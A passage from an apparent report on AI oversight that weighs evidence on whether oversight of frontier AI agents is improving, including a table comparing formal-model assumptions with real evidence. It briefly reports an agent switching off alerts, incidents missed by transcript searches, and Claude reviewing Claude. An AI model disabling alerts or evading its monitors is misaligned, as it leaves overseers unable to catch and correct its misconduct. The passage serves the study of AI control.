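There is a good case that oversight is getting stronger. In October 2025, Anthropic's scheme consisted of one pilot report, an internal review and a review by METR. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents that the companies use internally. By the end of the year, evaluators had desks inside Anthropic, and three states had passed laws on frontier AI. Companies also published fairly detailed accounts of embarrassing incidents, including one discovered as a direct result of preparing transcripts for METR.

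Most of these gains concern access, good faith and legal power. They do much less to help overseers judge a capable agent, which is the subject of METR's most serious doubts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* measures oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an extra evaluator or a new reporting duty counts only if it leads someone to prevent or reduce harm. The agents are also improving quickly, so the risk can grow even as overseers get better. For example, the overseers' chance of catching a given agent's misconduct might rise from 50% to 60%, then fall to 30% with the next, more capable agent.

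The table compares some of the assumptions in the formal models with this evidence.

| Property | An assumption in the models | Evidence of strength | Evidence of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | The judge knows what the agent knows | Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts | An earlier search missed an incident for months |
| Judgement | The judge is always right about the last step of a debate | METR openly rejected one of Anthropic's arguments | Jurkovic and colleagues doubt that Anthropic would detect a higher risk |
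| Acting in time | Overseers win every race to the stop button | The US government had two models withdrawn | Users often lack the time and authority to intervene |
| Good faith | The mentor shows what they would really do | Anthropic can't veto METR's new assessments | Companies choose their evaluators and can redact evidence |
| Freedom from influence | The overseer's catch rate is fixed | Outsiders attack the monitors to find weaknesses | An agent switched off alerts, and Claude reviews Claude |
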